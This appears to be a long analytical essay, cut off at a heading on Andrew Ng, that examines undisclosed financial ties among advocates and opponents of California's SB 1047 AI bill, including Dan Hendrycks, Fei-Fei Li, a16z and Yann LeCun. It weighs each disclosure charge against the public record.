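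The more troubling example of secrecy came from RAND, a think tank. In April 2023 its researcher Jeff Alstott emailed a detailed licensing proposal to members of a separate policy network and said he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staffers. He asked the recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet. RAND said the proposal wasn't final. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million for AI research that month. RAND said the money had no bearing on its recommendations, and the timing alone doesn't show that it did.

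Moskovitz responded by pledging any returns from Anthropic to his philanthropic work. That would prevent him from profiting personally, but it is not divestment, because a rise in Anthropic's value would still increase the budgets of the organisations he funds.

Bordelon's article contains no statement about Politico's own interests, but it does identify the positions of the main critics it quotes. Deborah Raji of Berkeley and Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University both wanted Congress to deal with harms from existing systems, and Venkatasubramanian had co-written the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Readers of the article could see that the two were competing with Open Philanthropy's grantees for lawmakers' attention.

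### Gray Swan and SB 1047

Hendrycks directed the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco non-profit that had received about $10 million from Open Philanthropy. He was also a safety adviser to Elon Musk's company xAI. According to Time, he said he took a $1 annual salary and no equity in xAI to avoid conflicts of interest.

CAIS's lobbying arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, co-sponsored SB 1047. In California, a sponsor is an outside group that helps a legislator develop and promote a bill. The Action Fund's policy counsel, Nathan Calvin, said on a podcast in May 2024 that it had provided technical advice but that Senator Wiener and his staff had made the final decisions.

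Hendrycks had also co-founded Gray Swan, which sells tools for testing and protecting AI systems. His work for the bill and the company's public launch overlapped in July 2024:

- **2 July:** He testified for the bill before the state's Judiciary Committee.
- **15 July:** Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, mentioned his xAI role and CAIS's funding from Open Philanthropy, but not Gray Swan. He had not answered her request for comment.
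- **16 July:** Gray Swan launched publicly.
- **17 July:** Hendrycks replied on X to people who said he had a conflict of interest.
- **19 July:** The online publication Pirate Wires published the charge at length.
- **25 July:** Gray Swan announced that he would divest.

The Pirate Wires article *The Conflict of Interest at the Heart of CA's AI Bill* is dated 19 June in one copy (Gorrell, 2024) and 19 July in another (Pirate Wires, 2024). The June date must be wrong, because the article refers to the testimony of 2 July and to a launch "on Tuesday". Gray Swan's launch announcement, *Systems online* (2024), is dated Tuesday, 16 July 2024.

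Gorrell argued that Hendrycks could profit from a market that his organisation had helped to create, because Gray Swan's products might supply what SB 1047's outside audits needed. He also suggested that the company could gain great power over the industry by setting the standards for safe models. As evidence, he cited a contract worth about £129,000 that Gray Swan had won from the British government, partly to measure the offensive cyber capabilities of AI systems. The contract shows that a government would pay for this kind of work, but not that SB 1047 would have produced more of it.

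Pirate Wires quoted a partial answer that Hendrycks had already given on X. He compared the bill's audits to those of the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers. The auditor would ask "did you actually do the stuff you said you did", and would not judge whether the developer's testing was good enough. He said Gray Swan did not intend or plan to offer such audits and that he wasn't involved in any effort to do so. Gorrell objected that a company can change its plans. He also pointed out that Hendrycks had called himself an adviser, while Gray Swan's website listed him as co-founder and chief strategy adviser.

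### Whether the audit rule would have helped Gray Swan

Descriptions of the audit rule differ. Covington & Burling's *California Governor Vetoes AI Safety Bill* (2024) calls it a requirement for "third-party safety audits", which sounds like work for a company that tests models. The final text is closer to Hendrycks's account. The auditor would have checked whether the developer had complied with the bill, and an accounting or consulting firm could have done much of that by examining records and interviewing staff.

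Gorrell's charge is stronger if it rests on the bill's duty to test models rather than on its audits. An auditor needs evidence from the developer that it tested its model. Gray Swan advertised its first product, Shade, as a way for companies to assess the risks of their AI systems continually. A developer could have bought Shade to meet the testing duty and then shown the results to an auditor from another firm. On this reading, a promise not to do audits answers only part of the charge.

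The extra business might have been small. The bill covered very few developers, and Hendrycks told Bloomberg that most companies were already doing safety tests under President Biden's executive order, as Goldman reported. He also said the bill would put those tests into law, where a later president couldn't rescind them. A seller of testing tools would gain more from permanent demand than from demand that might end with the next administration.

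The bill could plausibly have changed the value of Hendrycks's stake in Gray Swan, although nobody has shown by how much. Suppose, with invented figures, that the bill had led ten developers each to spend an extra $1 million a year on outside testing tools, and that Gray Swan had won 30% of the business. That $3 million a year would be trivial to a company like Google but could be a large part of a startup's revenue.

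The claim about power over the industry is much weaker. Pirate Wires first reported that a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, could designate the outside auditors, which would have given a company with friends at the agency a real advantage. The publication later corrected this, because the bill didn't give the agency that power. It also added Calvin's account that Wiener contacted CAIS, which set up the Action Fund, and that Wiener then asked the fund to co-sponsor the bill.

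### The divestment

Gray Swan (2024) published its answer on 25 July, nine days after the launch. The company said that it had no position on SB 1047 and that its products "are not and will not be designed" to meet the bill's audit requirements. It also said that it would never be a compliance auditing company and that its business model was independent of the bill. This answer went further than Hendrycks's earlier statement about intentions. The company didn't directly address whether developers might use Shade to meet their testing duties, though it did say it built its products for AI developers of every size.

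The company also announced that Hendrycks had decided to divest his entire financial stake, "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict". He would stay on as an unpaid adviser without equity. Goldman (2024), in *Elon Musk’s xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*, later reported that Hendrycks had announced the same decision on X. The legislature had not yet held its final votes on the bill when he announced it.

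On the four disclosure questions, Hendrycks had a tie whose value the bill could have changed, but it is less clear whether he disclosed it. Gray Swan had not yet been announced when he testified on 2 July, so a legislator could hardly have discovered his stake by looking up the company. Gorrell didn't say whether Hendrycks had told the committee about it. The launch announcement said that two CAIS founders were among the company's leaders, but it named neither and didn't mention the bill.

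His response to the last question went further than the usual rules, which at most require an advocate to disclose a stake. In his unpaid role he still had some interest in the company's success, and perhaps friends there, but no longer a share of its profits. He had been stricter at xAI, where he never took equity. The charge would have been much weaker if he had done the same at Gray Swan or had named the company when he testified.

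How much Hendrycks gave up is uncertain. Astral Codex Ten wrote that he had given away about $20 million in AI company equity, but a footnote in the same post clarifies that his Gray Swan stake "wasn't worth anywhere near that amount". The $20 million was equity in xAI that, by his own account, he turned down. Gray Swan has since become more valuable. It announced a $40 million funding round and told potential customers that tightening regulation was raising the cost of unsecured AI. That sales pitch supports the general idea that regulation can help such a company, but it is little evidence of the effect of SB 1047 in 2024.

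In November 2024, after the veto, Hendrycks became an adviser to Scale AI, which labels data for training AI models. He told Goldman that he had no equity there and that the role paid "$12 a year instead of $1". In April 2025, SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025) still listed a symbolic $1 salary and no equity for his xAI role.

### The accusers' own ties

Pirate Wires published its charge as journalism, and readers had reason to ask about its interests too. Its editor held a post at Founders Fund, a venture capital firm whose stake in SB 1047 would have depended on its portfolio. Gorrell's article doesn't mention the editor's post or who owned the publication. A publication can disclose such facts elsewhere, so the omission doesn't prove concealment, and an editor's job is a weaker tie for the reporter than owning shares himself would be. But Gorrell was asking whether Hendrycks had a financial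 reason to support the bill, and a sentence about Founders Fund would have let readers apply the same test to Pirate Wires.

Advocacy groups that campaigned against the bill, such as Alliance for the Future, should also meet that standard. A group's relevant tie is usually its funding, so a group that accuses Hendrycks of a conflict should name any of its large donors that had money in AI. Disclosure matters less when an opponent's name already reveals its interest. The newsletter From the New World, which opposed SB 1047, listed a16z and startups led by Y Combinator among the bill's other opponents. Anyone who knew what those firms did could see that they had money at stake, but readers could not have guessed from Hendrycks's title at CAIS that he owned part of Gray Swan.

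## August 2024: Fei-Fei Li's article against SB 1047 and her company World Labs

On 6 August 2024, twelve days after Gray Swan announced that Hendrycks would divest, Fortune published Fei-Fei Li's opinion article against SB 1047. Li is a Stanford computer scientist known for developing ImageNet, a database of over 15 million images that helped researchers teach computers to recognise objects. The article didn't mention World Labs, the AI company she had founded that spring with money from a16z.

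### What Li argued

In *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm*, Li (2024) argued that SB 1047 would do the most damage to the public sector, universities and "little tech", which were already at a disadvantage to the largest technology companies. She wrote that if someone misused a model, the bill would hold both that person and the model's original developer liable. Because no developer can predict every use of a model, she argued, developers would "pull back and act defensively".

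She also objected to what she called the "kill switch", the bill's requirement that developers be able to shut a large model down. She argued that programmers would hesitate to download a model and build on it if they thought someone could delete it, and predicted that this would "devastate the open-source community". She said universities would suffer too, because computer science students learn by studying models that anyone can download.

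Li acknowledged that academic models fell below the bill's threshold. She argued that they would rise above it if governments gave universities far more computing power, which she had urged President Biden to do. She also complained that the bill ignored bias and deepfakes. She said she was not against AI legislation and offered to work with Senator Wiener on a better bill.

Li's article did not mention CalCompute, the public computing cluster that SB 1047 proposed, although it was meant to ease the shortage she described. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), two members of Congress who opposed the bill, supported CalCompute but noted that its funding was unclear.

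A line under Li's name gave her doctorate and described her as "a computer scientist who is widely credited with being the 'Godmother of AI'". It left out World Labs and her Stanford professorship, which others mentioned when they cited her. The page linked to a longer biography, but even if that biography named World Labs, readers would have had to open it to learn of the tie.

Editors often write such lines, so the omission could have been Fortune's or Li's. The format allowed for disclosure. Beneath Li's article, Fortune linked to a commentary about OpenAI's threat to AI startups whose author said "I run one" in the headline.

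### World Labs and its investors

World Labs launched publicly on 13 September 2024, more than five weeks after the article, and announced that it had raised $230 million. Bloomberg's *AI Pioneer Fei-Fei Li Raises $230 Million for New Startup World Labs* named the lead investors as a16z, the venture firm NEA, and Radical Ventures, a Canadian venture firm where Li was a scientific partner. Verdict listed Martin Casado of a16z, one of the bill's most prominent opponents, among the individuals behind the lead investments.

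The company planned to build models that generate three-dimensional spaces and reason about them. Li had started it with three other computer scientists, and it had 20 employees. The launch reports don't give the size of her stake, but founders normally own a substantial part of a company this young.

Readers of her article might therefore have wanted to know about both her tie to World Labs (and through it to a16z) and her tie to Radical Ventures, which had also funded Cohere, a builder of large language models.

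### What the public already knew

All of this was public by August. On 6 May, three months before it published Li's article, Fortune told its newsletter readers about the startup. Goldman (2024), in *The ‘godmother’ of AI is getting into the startup game*, cited a Reuters report that named a16z and Radical Ventures as investors. The company's name and the amount it had raised were not yet public.

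In July, the Financial Times reported that Li had created World Labs in April while on partial leave from Stanford, that it had raised money twice, and that investors valued it at more than $1 billion, according to an excerpt in OODA Loop's *‘Godmother of AI’ Fei-Fei Li builds $1bn start-up in 4 months*. One of the newspaper's unnamed sources put the latest round at about $100 million. Quartz repeated the valuation, as did The Verge on 17 July. The Verge's report, reproduced in techyes' *The ‘godmother of AI’ has a new startup already worth $1 billion*, has a16z and Radical Ventures in the subheading.

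Anyone who searched for Li's name on 6 August could therefore have found the company and its main backers within minutes. The $230 million total and the full list of investors came out only in September. It would be wrong to accuse Li of hiding the company's existence, but most people who read an opinion article do not research its author. Those who did not had no reason to suspect that Li was running a startup herself when she defended startups against the bill.

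Li may have had a commercial reason not to mention World Labs. The company was still unannounced, she did not respond to the Financial Times's requests for comment, and both investors declined to comment. Founders often keep a new company quiet until they have something to show. That could explain why she would not name World Labs or describe its product, but it is a weaker reason for leaving out the tie altogether. She could have written that she was starting an AI company with venture capital backing without revealing anything newspapers hadn't already printed.

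Hendrycks also had a stake in an unannounced company, Gray Swan, when he spoke about the bill a month earlier. His position was worse than Li's in one respect, because no newspaper had yet reported on Gray Swan when he testified on 2 July, so legislators had less chance of discovering his stake than Li's readers had of discovering hers. He later gave up his stake, while Li went on building her company. It would be unreasonable to expect a founder to sell her company before writing an article, and a sentence disclosing Li's stake would have been enough.

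### The charge by Hashim and Lovely

On 9 August, three days after Li's article appeared, Shakeel Hashim wrote in his newsletter Transformer that the article "doesn't disclose her significant conflict of interest". He said the conflict was the $100 million her startup had raised from investors including a16z, which he described as the leader of the campaign against the bill.

The public evidence supported nearly all of this. The tie existed, Li hadn't mentioned it in the article, and a16z was campaigning hard. Hashim stated the $100 million figure as fact, though it came from one anonymous source. He did not claim that the money had changed Li's mind.

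Garrison Lovely went further after Newsom's veto, writing in The Guardian that Li had "parroted" a16z's misleading talking points, "never disclosing" that she ran a billion-dollar startup backed by the firm. He is right about the disclosure if he meant the article. "Parroted" implies that she took her arguments from her investor, and the only evidence Lovely offered for that was that her arguments resembled the firm's.

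Li's objections resembled those of a16z. In an open letter that Goldman quoted in July, a16z had warned that the bill would "stifle open-source AI development" and have a chilling effect on investment. Li wrote that it would stifle the open-source community and chill California's AI industry. But these were the standard objections to the bill, and Goldman attributed much the same ones to large technology companies, startups and open-source groups. Two people who think a law will discourage open models will probably describe the danger in similar words, whether or not one has invested in the other.

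Lovely repeated the charge in the magazine Jacobin, writing in *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* that "nowhere in Fortune" or in the statements from Congress did anyone mention Li's startup. This is true of Li's article but not of Fortune as a whole, because its newsletter had covered the startup in May.

Lovely disclosed in his Guardian article that he was writing a book on the politics of AI, that groups sympathetic to the bill had commissioned or conducted the polls he cited, and that Encode, whose staff member he quoted, had co-sponsored the bill. Encode later republished the article on its website.

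Neither Hashim's newsletter nor Lovely's Guardian article includes a reply from Li, World Labs or Fortune, and neither writer said whether he had asked for one. The lack of a reply is not an admission, but it leaves some basic facts unsettled, including whether Li told Fortune's editors about World Labs.

### How the article reached Congress

Other opponents quickly took up the article, and most described Li as an academic. On 7 August CalChamber, the state's main business lobby, promoted it in *‘Godmother of AI’ Warns SB 1047 AI Bill Restricts Innovation*, which introduced her as a professor and co-director of Stanford's Human-Centered AI Institute.

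On 15 August eight California Democrats in the House of Representatives, including Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, wrote to Newsom opposing the bill. Lovely reported in Jacobin that their letter prominently cited Li's article. The next day Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, issued *Pelosi Statement in Opposition to California Senate Bill 1047* (Pelosi, 2024). She referred "interested parties to Stanford scholar Fei-Fei Li", whom she called California's top AI academic, and linked to the Fortune article.

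Fortune also did not mention World Labs alongside Li's opposition until its report of the veto on 29 September. On 15 July, ten weeks after writing about her startup, Goldman had listed Li among the bill's critics as a "Stanford professor". On 26 August, Brice (2024), in *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI’s potentially catastrophic danger*, reported that Pelosi and her colleagues sided with Li, "a Stanford University computer scientist and former Google researcher". In the veto report, *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, Brice (2024) mentioned the company and its $230 million in the same sentence that called Li a vocal opponent. By then Newsom had rejected the bill and chosen Li to help draft proposals for a new one.

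The missing disclosure mattered more when others cited the article, as Pelosi's statement shows. Readers of the article could weigh Li's reasons, but Pelosi was asking people to trust Li as an independent expert, and World Labs was directly relevant to how independent she was. Li isn't solely responsible, because Pelosi's staff could have found the company as easily as anyone else.

It is hard to tell how much difference Li's article made. In Lovely's view, Pelosi's statement was probably the "death knell" for the bill. But Newsom said he vetoed it because it applied strict standards to large systems even when they did basic tasks. In a letter to the Speaker of the California Assembly on 19 August, Lofgren and Eshoo based their opposition on fifteen congressional hearings since 2019, advice from their committee's staff, and regular contact with academics, companies and venture capital firms.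 They didn't mention Li, and they would very likely have opposed the bill without her.

Lovely also raised Pelosi's finances. Her 2023 disclosure listed between $16 million and $80 million of her husband's stocks and options in Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Her spokesperson told Lovely that Pelosi owned no stocks and had "no prior knowledge or subsequent involvement in any transactions." That answers a suspicion about trading on inside information, but not whether the bill could have changed the value of her husband's existing holdings. However, the share prices of Google's parent, Microsoft and Nvidia showed no sign of a large effect after the veto.

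Venture capitalists had less need to explain their interest. Casado told a Fortune conference in December 2024, "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias, right?" Brice (2024), in *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation*, reported that Casado hoped academics and technologists would inform policymakers in future. Li was both an academic and a technologist, but she was also a founder of World Labs, in which Casado's firm had invested.

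### Whether the investment came before the opposition

The earliest record of Li's opposition to SB 1047 is Goldman's article of 15 July, which reported that she had already come out against the bill. Reuters had named a16z as an investor in her company by early May, and Li had joined Radical Ventures in 2023, before the bill existed. The dates therefore don't show that she opposed the bill before a16z invested, so they don't rule out the investment as a cause of her opposition.

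They don't count for much against her either. She may have disliked the bill from the day she read it, but it was only a few months old when she started the company, so she had hardly any time to take a public position on it before she had the tie.

Her older views are a better guide to at least part of her argument. Goldman wrote in May 2024 that Li was lobbying that spring in Washington for academic researchers. Li asked Biden for a "moonshot investment" in computing power and data, and told the Washington Post that industry concentrates on profit while public research aims at "creating public goods". Her Fortune article repeats the moonshot phrase and the concern that universities are falling behind. Her career also fits this concern, since ImageNet was an academic project and the Stanford institute she co-directed was founded in 2019.

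This makes it likely that her worry about universities was sincere and had little to do with World Labs. It is weaker evidence that the rest of the article was sincere, because her record before 2024 doesn't show what she thought about liability or shutdown duties. Someone can want more public money for academic computing and still support liability for the largest developers, and SB 1047 combined the two by including a plan for CalCompute.

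### What the bill could have cost World Labs

Reuters' *'AI godmother' Fei-Fei Li raises $230 million to launch AI startup* reported that World Labs would train its own foundation models, which are large, general-purpose models. SB 1047 could have covered the company directly, but only if it trained a model that passed the bill's training thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million.

If a leading AI chip does roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $139 million. World Labs' last funding round known in August, about $100 million, would not have paid for that. The $230 million announced in September would have paid for one such training run and left about $91 million for salaries, data, failed experiments and other expenses.

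With 20 employees, World Labs was unlikely to train a model large enough to be covered by the bill in its first few years, but it might have done so later if its methods worked and it raised much more money. Investors pay for that later success, so even legal duties that were years away could slightly reduce the company's value. If there was a 20% chance that World Labs would one day train a covered model, and testing, audits and possible liability would then have cost it $20 million, the expected loss would be $4 million, or 0.4% of a $1 billion valuation. These figures are invented, but the expected loss would be large only if one assumed a high chance of coverage or a real prospect of causing a catastrophe.

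The direct financial interest was therefore probably small. Li's relationship with her investors may have mattered more. A young company that trains its own models usually needs to raise money again, and whether its existing investors take part affects whether others do. Its founder therefore has a reason not to campaign publicly for a bill that one of her lead investors is fighting. But Li could have protected that relationship by staying silent, and there is no evidence that a16z asked her to write anything.

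Her role at Radical Ventures is harder to assess. Wiener said the bill would apply to businesses headquartered elsewhere if they served Californians, so it could have covered Cohere if the company had trained a large enough model. It is unclear from reports of Li's position as scientific partner whether she received a share of the fund's profits. If she received only an advisory fee, the bill would have barely affected it.

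World Labs was one of Andreessen Horowitz's many investments. The firm told Wiener on 2 August that the bill would "hinder innovation and investment" in AI (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024), as a fund that invests in AI would fear. Any loss to the firm would have come mainly through its other investments. Nvidia, AMD and Intel, whose venture arms invested in World Labs, also had more at stake elsewhere. They sell chips to developers of covered models, and those sales are worth far more to them than a minority stake in a startup.

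### Geoffrey Hinton's investment

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the bill's best-known supporters, had also invested in World Labs, according to Bloomberg and Verdict. Bloomberg reported that he was an investor in Radical Ventures as well. On 7 August, the day after Li's article, he and three other professors had written to Newsom and the leaders of the legislature in support of SB 1047. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), they described themselves as "senior artificial intelligence technical and policy researchers" and called the bill the bare minimum for effective regulation.

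If Li should have disclosed World Labs, Hinton should have too, provided he had already invested when he signed the letter. The launch reports don't give the date of each investment, so he may have invested later. Hashim, who quoted the letter in the newsletter that criticised Li, could hardly have known about Hinton's investment, which became public five weeks later.

The two cases still differ, because Li had founded the company and was running it, while Hinton was one of many investors, including the actor Ashton Kutcher and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. A loss at World Labs would presumably have mattered far less to Hinton than to Li.

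Hinton, an investor in World Labs, took the opposite side from Li and supported the bill. If the bill threatened the company, he was speaking against his own interest, and his support deserves extra weight. If he thought the bill would not affect the company, he risked nothing financially by supporting it, but the financial case against Li is also weaker. Critics can't consistently say that Hinton's support went against his financial interest and also dismiss the possibility that the bill would have hurt World Labs.

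His investment refutes one crude form of the charge, that anyone with money in World Labs would oppose SB 1047. It can't show how Li's larger stake as a founder, or her dealings with a16z, affected her.

### Marcus's reply to the argument

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, answered Li in an open letter that did not mention her company. He wrote that he respected her work and was sure she had written in good faith. He asked her to reconsider, saying she had misdescribed the bill. Some of his corrections hold up better than others.

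He was clearest on the shutdown duty. As he understood the bill at the time, the duty did not apply to open models that had left the original developer's control. The final text has the same limit, so Li was wrong to describe programmers losing software they had downloaded. After the veto, Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* called her claim false for the same reason.

The mistake doesn't refute her broader worry about open models, which Meta shared. Lofgren and Eshoo made the same argument without the error, writing that the bill would push developers towards closed models. Whether many would have done so is a prediction, and the limit on the shutdown duty is irrelevant to it.

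On liability, Marcus objected that the bill did not require developers to foresee every misuse. It required reasonable safeguards against "critical harms" such as mass casualties. Li's article mentioned none of this, and her readers might have thought that a developer would be liable for any misuse of its model. But the bill was harsher when Li wrote in early August than it later became, and even a cautious developer had more to fear from it than from the final version. Brice reported that Anthropic had objected to an earlier version because it let the attorney general sue for negligence even if no disaster had occurred, though Wiener had insisted in July that a lawsuit required both a failure to take precautions and a catastrophe. Amendments later in August met many of the industry's complaints and replaced the criminal penalty for lying to the government with a civil one.

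Marcus's point about the threshold was only half right. He wrote that Li had not made clear that much of the bill applied only to models costing $100 million or more. She did mention that figure, but late in the article and with an error. She described the bill as covering models that used a certain amount of computing power "or" cost $100 million, when a model had to meet both conditions. The bill she described would eventually have covered cheap models as the price of computing fell.

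He added that companies able to afford such training were presumably worth billions and were "not exactly 'little-tech'". Li's own company complicates that claim, because World Labs had 20 employees despite a valuation above $1 billion, and by September it had raised enough to pay for one covered model. Li could have mentioned it as an example of a startup that the bill might one day reach, which would also have told her readers about her stake.

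Marcus also complained that Li proposed nothing to deal with catastrophic risks, which is true of her article apart from her offer to work with Wiener. Li complained about deepfakes but didn't mention Wiener's answer, which he had given Goldman in July, that other California bills dealt with such harms and that "you can't do everything in one bill". Newsom signed 17 AI bills that season, including measures against election deepfakes.

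Marcus described himself more fully at the end of his letter than Fortune had described Li. He signed as an emeritus professor at New York University, the founder of an AI company that Uber had bought, and the author of *Taming Silicon Valley*, so readers could consider whether he had an interest in promoting his book.

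## August and September 2024: LeCun, Ng, investors, and professors with companies

Li's article did not mention World Labs. Meta and a16z wrote to Senator Wiener about SB 1047 under their own names, so it was clear they were not neutral experts. People with two roles are harder to judge because they can choose which one to list when they give an opinion. In September 2024, Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, signed a letter against the bill as a professor at New York University (NYU).

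### What Meta and a16z stood to lose

In June 2024 Rob Sherman, a Meta vice-president, told Wiener in a five-page letter that the bill created "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. He meant that companies and governments had not yet agreed on benchmarks for safety testing. He also complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers". Wiener replied that the bill did not cover startups or ban open models.

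The bill would have applied directly to Meta, which the Carnegie Endowment (2024) listed with Google and OpenAI among the developers who would be subject to it. According to a letter from Andreessen Horowitz, Meta had used more than 3 × 10^25 operations to train its open model Llama 3.1-405B, and the computing power developers used for training was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, Meta would have passed the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations within about ten months.

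The fines would have been small for a company of Meta's size, at most $10 million for a first violation involving a model with a computing cost of $100 million. The bill was a greater threat to Meta's practice of giving models away. A developer can shut down a model on its own servers but cannot recall one that people have downloaded. Meta might have had to pay damages if it had taken too little care and someone used its model to cause a catastrophe. The Decoder suggested that Meta might want its open models to become a kind of operating system, which would give it a commercial reason to keep releasing them.

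a16z's letter, dated 2 August, came from its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy. It stated the firm's interest near the top: over $35 billion in committed capital and investments in nearly 100 AI companies, including developers of open models. Ramaswamy added that several of these companies had raised well over $100 million to pay for training. That is a clear disclosure, although it doesn't list the companies. Lovely (2024), in *California’s AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, complained that a16z presented itself as the champion of "little tech" without mentioning its stakes in OpenAI and Facebook. He also pointed out that the firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen sat on Facebook's board. Because of that link, a reader should give the combined opposition of Meta and a16z somewhat less weight than that of two unconnected companies.

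Some companies opposed the bill less openly. OpenAI took no public position until August, but it belonged to TechNet, a trade association that was already campaigning against the bill. Lovely reported that Google, Meta, Amazon, Apple and Anthropic were also members. Readers of a trade association's letter can see that an industry has an interest, but they have to look up the members to learn which companies are involved.

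Goldman reported that Hendrycks had told Bloomberg that venture capitalists would probably oppose the bill "irrespective of its content". If he was right, their opposition would not be evidence about the bill's merits. But a16z also made specific claims about what the bill required, which anyone could check against the text.

### Whether a16z misdescribed the bill

On 1 July Wiener had accused a16z and the incubator Y Combinator of making false claims about the bill. This is separate from the conflict-of-interest charge, since a company can disclose its stake and still misstate what the bill does. *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (Wiener, 2024) lists the statements he objected to, and a16z answered him point by point in an August letter. a16z was right on some points and wrong on others.

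Y Combinator had written that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener called this categorically false, because perjury requires a knowing lie, and said a16z's milder statement, that the bill would impose "in some cases criminal liability", was misleading. Ramaswamy replied that the bill did require developers to certify their models' risks under penalty of perjury. He conceded that Wiener was "generally correct" about deliberate conduct but argued that company officers would have to swear to guesses about uncertain dangers. Under the bill's July text, Y Combinator's claim was wrong, while a16z's was accurate but left out that honest mistakes were not crimes. Wiener later told Lawfare (2024) that some people at a16z had also been telling developers they would go to prison. The legislature removed the perjury penalty later in August.

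Wiener wrote that the bill covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. Ramaswamy pointed out that the text set no minimum cost for fine-tuning, and the legislature closed this gap with a $10 million floor in the final bill. Ramaswamy's broader claim, that even early-stage startups routinely spent more than $100 million on training, was weaker, because his evidence was that several had raised that much. The bill counted the cost of training a single model, and it also required 10^26 operations, a level that Wiener said no publicly released model had reached.

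Wiener wrote that the duty to shut down a model ended once the model left its developer's possession, and that he had amended the bill to make this clear. Ramaswamy thought this limit applied only to derivatives of a covered model, while the duty to shut down the model itself applied wherever it was. The answer depends on whether a downloaded copy counts as a derivative. Lawyers often disagree about such questions, and the disagreement isn't evidence of dishonesty.

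Wiener said moving out of California would not help a developer, because the bill applied to anyone doing business in the state. Ramaswamy answered that the text never mentioned doing business in California, and that courts presume a state's law stops at its borders. He concluded that a developer could avoid the bill by moving, and that the bill was open to constitutional challenge either way. Newsom vetoed the bill, so no court had to rule on these questions.

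In *Lies and deception*, Lovely went further than Wiener and accused a16z of "misleading claims and outright lies". His best example was a16z's claim that developers would have to prove that their models "can't possibly be used" for certain dangerous purposes. The bill required "reasonable assurance", which under its text "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". Ramaswamy quoted the same words in August, when he complained that the bill didn't explain how much less than certainty would be enough. His complaint makes sense only if the bill didn't require certainty, so a16z's earlier claim was false.

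Calling it a lie would also require knowing that whoever wrote it had understood the bill. Lovely showed that the words were in the text at the time, so the mistake was careless at best. He also wrote that people spreading falsehoods about the bill had put "their personal profits" before the truth, but he offered little evidence of that motive beyond the falsehoods and the firm's financial stake. a16z did not respond to his request for comment.

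The same article criticised Li for not disclosing a16z's investment in her company. But to show that experts had helped write the bill, Lovely described Hendrycks only as an accomplished researcher who had developed leading AI benchmarks. He left out that the lobbying arm of Hendrycks's organisation had co-sponsored the bill and that Hendrycks advised xAI. Hendrycks had a much smaller financial interest than Li, since he had already announced that he would give up his stake in Gray Swan and, by his own account, held no xAI shares, but readers would still have wanted to know that he worked for one of the bill's sponsors.

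### Yann LeCun, Meta and New York University

LeCun had been accusing other AI companies of regulatory capture since 2023, and he opposed SB 1047 from early on. In June 2024 he asked whether the bill would end California's technology industry. He argued that startups and university researchers depended on open models. "Meta will be fine, but AI start-ups will just die," he wrote, as Lovely reported.

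LeCun's remark about Meta implies that he was not defending his employer. This is partly right, since Meta could easily have paid for lawyers, tests and audits. But Meta, one of the largest providers of open models, complained that month that the bill put unrealistic obligations on such providers. The rest of his prediction depends on whether Meta would have stopped releasing models. Startups would have lost their free models only if it had stopped, and Meta would then have lost something too.

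On 9 September, more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies wrote to Newsom asking him to sign the bill, and Geoffrey Hinton endorsed their letter. In a reply on X that month, LeCun said many of the bill's supporters had a "distorted view" of what AI would soon be able to do. According to VentureBeat, he blamed inexperience, naivety and "wild overestimates of their employer's lead". This is a charge of biased judgement, although it doesn't involve money. Some signatories worked for companies that opposed the bill, so they had little to gain at work from signing the letter. Lovely listed Meta among the signatories' employers.

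News reports nearly always mentioned LeCun's job. VentureBeat, Goldman and Lovely all identified him as Meta's chief scientist or chief AI scientist. LeCun had disclosed both this job and his NYU professorship to the Senate Intelligence Committee in *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (LeCun, 2023), which lists his Meta title under his name and mentions the professorship in the text.

None of the posts that Lovely and VentureBeat quoted makes clear whether LeCun was speaking for Meta or for himself, and neither accused him of a conflict of interest. Lovely ended his article by writing that "AI's capitalists" were defending what they saw as their material interests, but he did not apply this to LeCun by name. Most of LeCun's public statements were printed with his employer's name, so critics had little to uncover.

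LeCun has since left Meta, announcing his departure in November 2025, according to *AI godfather Yann LeCun calls Meta billionaire AI chief Alexandr Wang ‘inexperienced’* (Ngo, 2026). *The rise of Yann LeCun* (Smith, 2025) reported that he planned to start his own AI company. Dartmouth's *Yann LeCun* lists him as founder and executive chairman of AMI Labs and still a professor at NYU. The company works on "world models", which predict what will happen when a system takes an action, according to TechCentral.ie. He also promotes Project Tapestry, in which a group of countries and organisations would train a shared frontier model and adapt it for their own use.

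LeCun still argues against regulating open models. In *On the importance of Open Source AI*, Belshaw (2026) published LeCun's speech to a United Nations conference and summarised part of it as a warning that exaggerated fears could lead to rules that destroy open alternatives. If LeCun had held this view only because Meta employed him, he would have had less reason to keep repeating it after he left. This evidence is not conclusive, because Tapestry also depends on open models, so he still has an interest in opposing their regulation.

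LeCun's personal stake may well have grown, since a founder usually owns far more of a company than an employee does. When he speaks about AI laws now, his relevant tie is to AMI Labs, which the description "former Meta chief AI scientist" omits. California's SB 53 would impose few requirements on the company until its annual revenue passed $500 million.

### Andrew Ng's companies

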